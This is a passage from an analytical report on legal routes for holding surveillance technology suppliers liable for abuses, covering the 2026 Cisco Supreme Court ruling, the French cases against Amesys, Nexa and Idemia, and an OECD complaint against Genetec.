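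The State Department recommends that companies report at least once a year on their checks and on credible complaints, and that they give outsiders a safe way to report misuse. A complaint channel is of little use to someone who does not know whose software identified them. Integrators could help by naming the component vendors in their public contracts with the police, which would also let a vendor discover sales that its resellers had not reported.

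## Lawsuits and prosecutions against suppliers

Export controls and vendor checks are meant to stop sales before anyone is hurt. People the police have already detained or tortured need a court that can order the supplier to pay, or a prosecutor who will charge it. The leading American case, against the network equipment maker Cisco, failed in the Supreme Court in June 2026 without reaching trial. French criminal proceedings over a sale to Libya began with a complaint in 2011 and had not reached trial by April 2026.

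### What the Falun Gong plaintiffs alleged

Falun Gong is a spiritual movement that spread in China in the 1990s. The Communist Party outlawed its organisations in 1999 and began a campaign of detention, forced conversion and torture against its members. In 2011, thirteen Chinese nationals and an American citizen, Charles Lee, sued Cisco and two of its executives in California, according to Oyez's online record of the case, *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe I*. They alleged that the Chinese authorities had used Cisco's technology to find practitioners, then detained and tortured them.

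Justice Sonia Sotomayor summarised the plaintiffs' complaint in her dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026). The plaintiffs said that the Party wanted a nationwide system, known as the Golden Shield, to track Falun Gong online, but that Chinese engineers lacked the skills to build it. They said that Cisco's chief executive met China's president and supported the project's aims. They also said that internal files called Falun Gong members "viruses", and that brochures at Chinese trade fairs presented Cisco's products as useful for the campaign against them. According to the complaint, the Party chose Cisco to submit designs in 2001 and later awarded it contracts.

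Engineers in San Jose then allegedly built a system that recognised Falun Gong members by their patterns of internet use and passed the results to the authorities. Cisco later added video surveillance, which the police combined with facial recognition to identify people at protests or religious gatherings. Officials also used information stored in the Golden Shield about some plaintiffs' families to threaten those plaintiffs into renouncing their beliefs.

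Cisco has denied customising its products for censorship or repression. The Golden Shield was a general programme to digitise Chinese policing, so a contract for it does not by itself show that a company meant to help persecute anyone. The plaintiffs' case therefore depended heavily on the alleged brochures, internal files and custom designs. No court has decided whether these allegations are true, because Cisco asked for dismissal before trial, and at that stage American judges assume the plaintiffs' facts are correct and decide only whether the law would give them a claim.

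### Fifteen years without a trial

The district court dismissed the suit in 2014 because it found the connection to the United States too weak and saw too little legal support for a claim against a company that had only helped. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, revived most of the suit. The judges held that victims could sue those who aid and abet torture, and that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Cisco knowingly did so from California. Cisco appealed to the Supreme Court with the US government's support.

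The plaintiffs relied on two laws. The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 lets foreigners sue in federal courts over wrongs that violate international law, but it does not list the wrongs that give them a right to sue. In 2004 the Supreme Court said that judges could, very cautiously, recognise a few such rights themselves. On 23 June 2026 the Court ruled by six votes to three that judges may not create any new ones.

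Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that these cases inherently involve foreign policy, which the Constitution leaves to the president and Congress. A lower-court judge had made the same point about Cisco, since a court could not hold the company liable without first finding that the Communist Party and China's police ministry had violated international law. Barrett also held that creating a right to sue is a job for Congress. Under the Court's recent decisions, judges must not create one if there is even one sound reason to think that Congress might not want it, and in her view such a reason always exists in this field.

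The majority left in place claims for three offences recognised in the eighteenth century: piracy, violating a promise of safe passage and infringing the rights of ambassadors. These are unlikely to help someone whom the police used a camera to find. And because victims can no longer sue under the statute over torture, they cannot use it to sue those who aided the torture either.

Lee, the American, also sued the two executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which allows a claim against an individual who "subjects" another person to torture. The Court rejected this claim eight to one. According to the majority, "subjects" means causing someone to undergo torture, whereas aiding and abetting also covers people one or more steps removed from the torturer. Justices Ketanji Brown Jackson and Elena Kagan agreed with the result but not with the suggestion that Congress must use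 the words "aid and abet". Someone who orders torture may still be liable, but vendors rarely give such orders.

### The dissent

Sotomayor, joined by Jackson and Kagan on the 1789 statute, accused the majority of overruling the 2004 decision without admitting it. She pointed out that Cisco had not disputed that international law forbids all seven alleged abuses and holds those who assist them liable. Presidents and Congress had condemned the persecution of Falun Gong for years, so she doubted that a suit against an American company would affect relations with China much. China also did not object to the suit, as it had in an earlier case.

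Sotomayor also rejected the fear that such cases would overwhelm the courts. One study had counted only 300 suits under the statute by 2022, of which 52 succeeded. The majority replied that many other plaintiffs had obtained large settlements. Sotomayor dissented alone on the torture law. She argued that a company that sets up a torture chamber with all the necessary tools subjects its victims to torture even if somebody else uses the tools.

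Her argument about foreign relations is persuasive in this case because the US government had already publicly blamed China. But the majority's view of Congress's role would have led to the same result even if China had welcomed the suit.

Scheffer (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech*, argues that the decision has made it harder to hold American companies liable for complicity abroad. Scheffer, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues, had joined a brief supporting the plaintiffs. The statute was already narrow, however. In 2013 the Court barred suits over conduct outside the United States, and in 2018 it barred suits against foreign corporations, so victims could not have used the statute against Huawei or NtechLab. The 2026 ruling mainly protects American companies that did the disputed work in the United States.

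### Knowledge or purpose

To hold someone liable for aiding and abetting, a court generally needs proof that another person committed the wrong, that the helper contributed substantially to it, and that the helper had a guilty state of mind. Courts disagree most about the state of mind. Some require only that the helper knew it was assisting the wrong, while others require that it acted for that purpose.

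Suppose an executive knows that the police torture the people his software finds, but cares only about the fee. He is liable if the court requires only knowledge. If it requires purpose, he may escape liability, unless the court infers purpose from his conduct, such as designing a function that had no other use.

Courts disagree about whether a supplier must have meant to help a crime or only known that it was helping, partly because international law is inconsistent. In 1946 a British military court in Hamburg convicted two managers of Tesch & Stabenow, a firm that distributed Zyklon B poison gas to Auschwitz, after prosecutors argued that they knew the gas was killing people. It was no defence that the firm did not make the gas. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also treated knowledge as enough. But the treaty that established the International Criminal Court refers to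 help given "for the purpose of facilitating" a crime. An appeals court in New York relied on that wording in 2009 when it required purpose in a case against Talisman Energy, a Canadian oil company that had operated in Sudan. The Ninth Circuit required only knowledge in the Cisco case.

Both standards have drawbacks. If courts require purpose, a seller that is indifferent to torture is less likely to be held liable than one that shares the torturer's aims, although both give the same help. If courts require only knowledge, a company may fear liability for selling ordinary goods to any government with a bad record. The other requirements for liability reduce this risk. In a 2023 case under an American terrorism law, the U.S. Supreme Court described aiding and abetting as "consciously and culpably" taking part in a wrong to help it succeed. It found that Twitter and other platforms had not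 done this merely by running services that members of the Islamic State could use like anyone else.

The Cisco ruling did not settle whether knowledge is enough, because the majority found that the plaintiffs had no claim under either standard.

### Why a distant vendor is harder to reach

Cisco allegedly dealt directly with the Chinese authorities and designed a system for them, whereas Alder, in the invented sale, only licensed a standard library to a distributor. A protester who wanted to sue Alder would have to fill several gaps in the evidence.

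The protester would first have to show that Alder's library was in the system and that it made the match. In Moscow, Masri could not establish which vendor's algorithm had flagged a particular person. The protester would then have to show that the match led to the detention, since the police might also have used an informer or a phone record.

Alder's state of mind would be harder still to prove. Liability under export law usually depends on what the exporter knew about the buyer or the end use, but aiding and abetting requires that the helper knew about the wrong itself. An invoice that names the police bureau proves that Alder knew its customer, but not that it knew the bureau was torturing people. A distributor that conceals the bureau's name may therefore protect Alder in court, even if Alder shares some moral responsibility for failing to ask.

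Victims have a stronger case against Cedar, the integrator, because it worked directly for the police. But an integrator is often based in the country where the abuse took place, and courts there may not hear the case. Victims may then be able to sue only the foreign vendor, against which their case is weak.

The best evidence against a component vendor usually shows that it did more than sell a standard part. Huawei's signed record of testing the "Uyghur alert" is one example, and a request for technical help that names the police unit would be another. A plaintiff who has only a procurement notice would probably lose under either standard.

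### What remains in the United States

The government can still punish a supplier that breaks the export rules. It must prove that the sale violated a licensing requirement, and in some cases that the supplier knew this, but not that the supplier aided torture. These cases can cover sales through intermediaries and to disguised buyers, as the Cadence settlement showed. They do not cover sales that needed no licence, and victims cannot start a case or expect a share of the penalty.

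Batt (2026) concludes in *Supreme Court Decimates Key Remedies for Tech Complicity in Human Rights Abuse* that the Cisco decision all but eliminated claims against technology companies under the two federal laws. Victims may still be able to sue under state law, for example for negligence or wrongful death, or ask an American court to apply the law of the country where they were harmed. In June 2024 a federal jury in Florida, applying Colombian law, ordered the banana company Chiquita to pay $38.3 million to families of people murdered by a paramilitary group it had financed.

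That verdict shows that such a claim can succeed, but Chiquita had paid the killers directly. A surveillance vendor would argue that it could not have foreseen what its reseller's customer would do. Time limits are another obstacle. Many states allow only a few years to bring an injury claim, and a victim may not learn whose software the police used until a leak many years later. A court applying Chinese law might also find that the police had acted legally.

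Congress could reopen the federal route. In 2016 it gave victims of terrorism an express right to sue those who knowingly provide substantial assistance to certain attacks, and it could do the same for victims of torture or persecution. Barrett's opinion does not prevent this, since her main objection was that courts should not create the right. To reach component vendors, the law would have to specify whether knowledge is enough for liability and whether it covers sales through distributors. Given the fate of earlier bills on police technology, such a law would probably face strong opposition.

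### Amesys and Nexa in France

In 2007 the French company Amesys agreed to supply Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya with EAGLE, a system for intercepting and analysing communications. In October 2011 the International Federation for Human Rights (FIDH) and a French human rights group filed a complaint accusing Amesys and its managers of complicity in torture, according to TRIAL International's *Universal Jurisdiction Annual Review 2026* (2026).

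The Paris prosecutor saw no sufficient grounds for an investigation, but an investigating judge opened one anyway in May 2012. French procedure allows victims to join a criminal case as civil parties, and six Libyans did. In 2016, dozens of documents from Gaddafi's security services emerged, reportedly showing that the services had used the technology to track, arrest and torture opponents. In 2021, the judges charged the company, two executives and two employees. In November 2022, an appeals court upheld the charges against the company and the executives but cancelled those against the employees.

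The judges finished their investigation in September 2025, after an expert had analysed what EAGLE could do. As of TRIAL International's April 2026 review, the prosecutor still had to recommend a trial or a dismissal, after which the judges would decide. French charges at this stage are not a finding of guilt. But the case has gone further than Cisco's in one respect, because the judges could collect evidence and order a technical analysis before any allegation was proved.

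The Amesys case could clarify how much a vendor has to know, but it will not settle what happens when a vendor sells through resellers, because Amesys signed its contract with the Libyan government. The French criminal code defines an accomplice as someone who knowingly helps to prepare or commit a crime. In 2021 France's highest court held, in a case about the cement company Lafarge, that an accomplice to crimes against humanity has to know of the crimes but does not have to share the criminals' aims. A Paris court has since ruled on charges that Lafarge financed terrorism in Syria, while the investigation into crimes against humanity continues, according to the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris (2026).

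A related complaint, from November 2017, concerns Egypt. FIDH's *Surveillance and torture in Egypt and Libya* says that Amesys had become Nexa Technologies and accuses it of selling surveillance equipment to the government of President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi. FIDH describes the deal as a sale to the government without an independent reseller. In November 2021 the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *French technology firm Nexa indicted for "complicity in torture and enforced disappearances"* reported that judges had charged the company. Its lawyer declined to comment. TRIAL International's *Universal Jurisdiction Annual Review 2024* (2024) lists the hearing of a key witness in the case. It is unclear whether Nexa still faces the charges, since appeals courts can cancel them, as happened with the two Amesys employees.

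In February 2025 the Paris Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal of a case against clothing companies that had allegedly used cotton from forced labour in Xinjiang. The prosecutor had argued that French courts lacked jurisdiction. Although the case concerned purchases rather than sales, it shows that a complaint about a company's distant partners can fail before a court considers what the company knew.

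### The claim against Idemia

A 2017 French law requires large companies to publish and carry out a "vigilance plan" that identifies serious human rights risks and sets out measures against them. In July 2022, two Kenyan human rights groups and the French organisation Data Rights asked a Paris court to order the biometrics company Idemia to improve its plan. Idemia had agreed in 2018 to supply equipment for Kenya's national digital identity system. The groups feared that the system would exclude minorities who already had trouble getting official papers, and that governments could misuse such products to violate human rights.

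The parties settled the case through mediation in 2023. Idemia expanded its safeguards for digital identity and adopted several of the groups' proposals. But the two sides reached no agreement on the risk of exclusion, according to the Kenya Human Rights Commission's *NGOs and IDEMIA agree to vigilance plan improvements*, which called the result "still far from what we hoped for". The announcement mentions no compensation. Clifford Chance's *French duty of vigilance* (2025) counted only one other settlement like it by March 2025.

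This route has a practical advantage over a claim for aiding and abetting, because the groups had to show only that Idemia's plan was inadequate, not that anyone had already been harmed or that Idemia knew of the harm. A court can order a company to correct its plan, and victims can seek damages if they prove that a faulty plan caused their injury. But the law applies only to companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide. It expressly covers the activities of a company and its subsidiaries, subcontractors and suppliers, but does not mention customers or resellers. Idemia had contracted directly with Kenya, and a claim about police who bought through a distributor would be harder to fit into the law.

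### A complaint about resellers in Iran

In December 2024, Justice for Iran and its partner Justice Beyond Borders filed a complaint against Genetec, a Canadian maker of security software, with the Canadian government's contact point for the OECD Guidelines. They alleged that Iranian partners and distributors were selling Genetec's Security Center, which combines video surveillance, access control and number plate recognition, and that Iranian government bodies could obtain it from them. Justice for Iran argued that a company cannot rely solely on indirect distribution in a country like Iran and should also check its distributors.

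In its final statement of May 2025, the contact point accepted only the part of the complaint about Genetec's human rights policy. It decided that the alleged sales did not merit further examination, and it did not offer mediation. According to OECD Watch, one of the complainants had wanted an exchange of information instead of mediation. The contact point recommended that Genetec consider putting its human rights policy in a single public document. Genetec did so, and Canada's National Contact Point (2026) closed the case.

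A public commitment gives campaigners something to hold Genetec to later. But the procedure did not establish whether Iranian police use the software, who sold it to them or what Genetec knew. These were the important questions for a complaint about resellers, and answering them would have required sales records that only Genetec and its partners hold.

### What each route can give a victim

| Route | Who can start it | What they have to show | What a victim can obtain |
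|---|---|---|---|
| Alien Tort Statute or Torture Victim Protection Act, against a supplier that only assisted | No one since June 2026 | – | Nothing, unless Congress changes the law |
| US export penalties | The government | A breach of the export rules, sometimes with knowledge | No payment, though the penalty may deter other sales |
| State law, or foreign law in a US court | Victims or their families | A breach of that law that caused their injury | Damages |
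| French criminal case | Prosecutors, or victims and certain groups as civil parties | That the supplier knowingly helped with the crime | A conviction and damages |
| French duty of vigilance | People and groups with an interest, after a formal notice | An inadequate plan, and for damages also that it caused the injury | A better plan, possibly damages |
| OECD complaint | Anyone with a legitimate interest, including campaign groups | A plausible and relevant breach of the Guidelines | Recommendations or a voluntary agreement |

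Victims who want money must use the legal routes that require the most proof, and for sales through resellers, most of that proof is in company files. In an American civil case, plaintiffs can demand these files from the company if the case survives an early motion to dismiss. The Falun Gong plaintiffs never got to use this power at a trial, and the Supreme Court's decision removes it for similar claims under the two federal laws. French investigating judges can search for the records themselves, but they cannot easily compel a distributor in Singapore or an integrator in China to cooperate. A vendor that records each end user's name would therefore make lawsuits easier to bring, so its lawyers have a reason to prefer that it not ask for names. A law that required vendors to keep these records, and treated missing ones as evidence against them, would remove the advantage of not asking.
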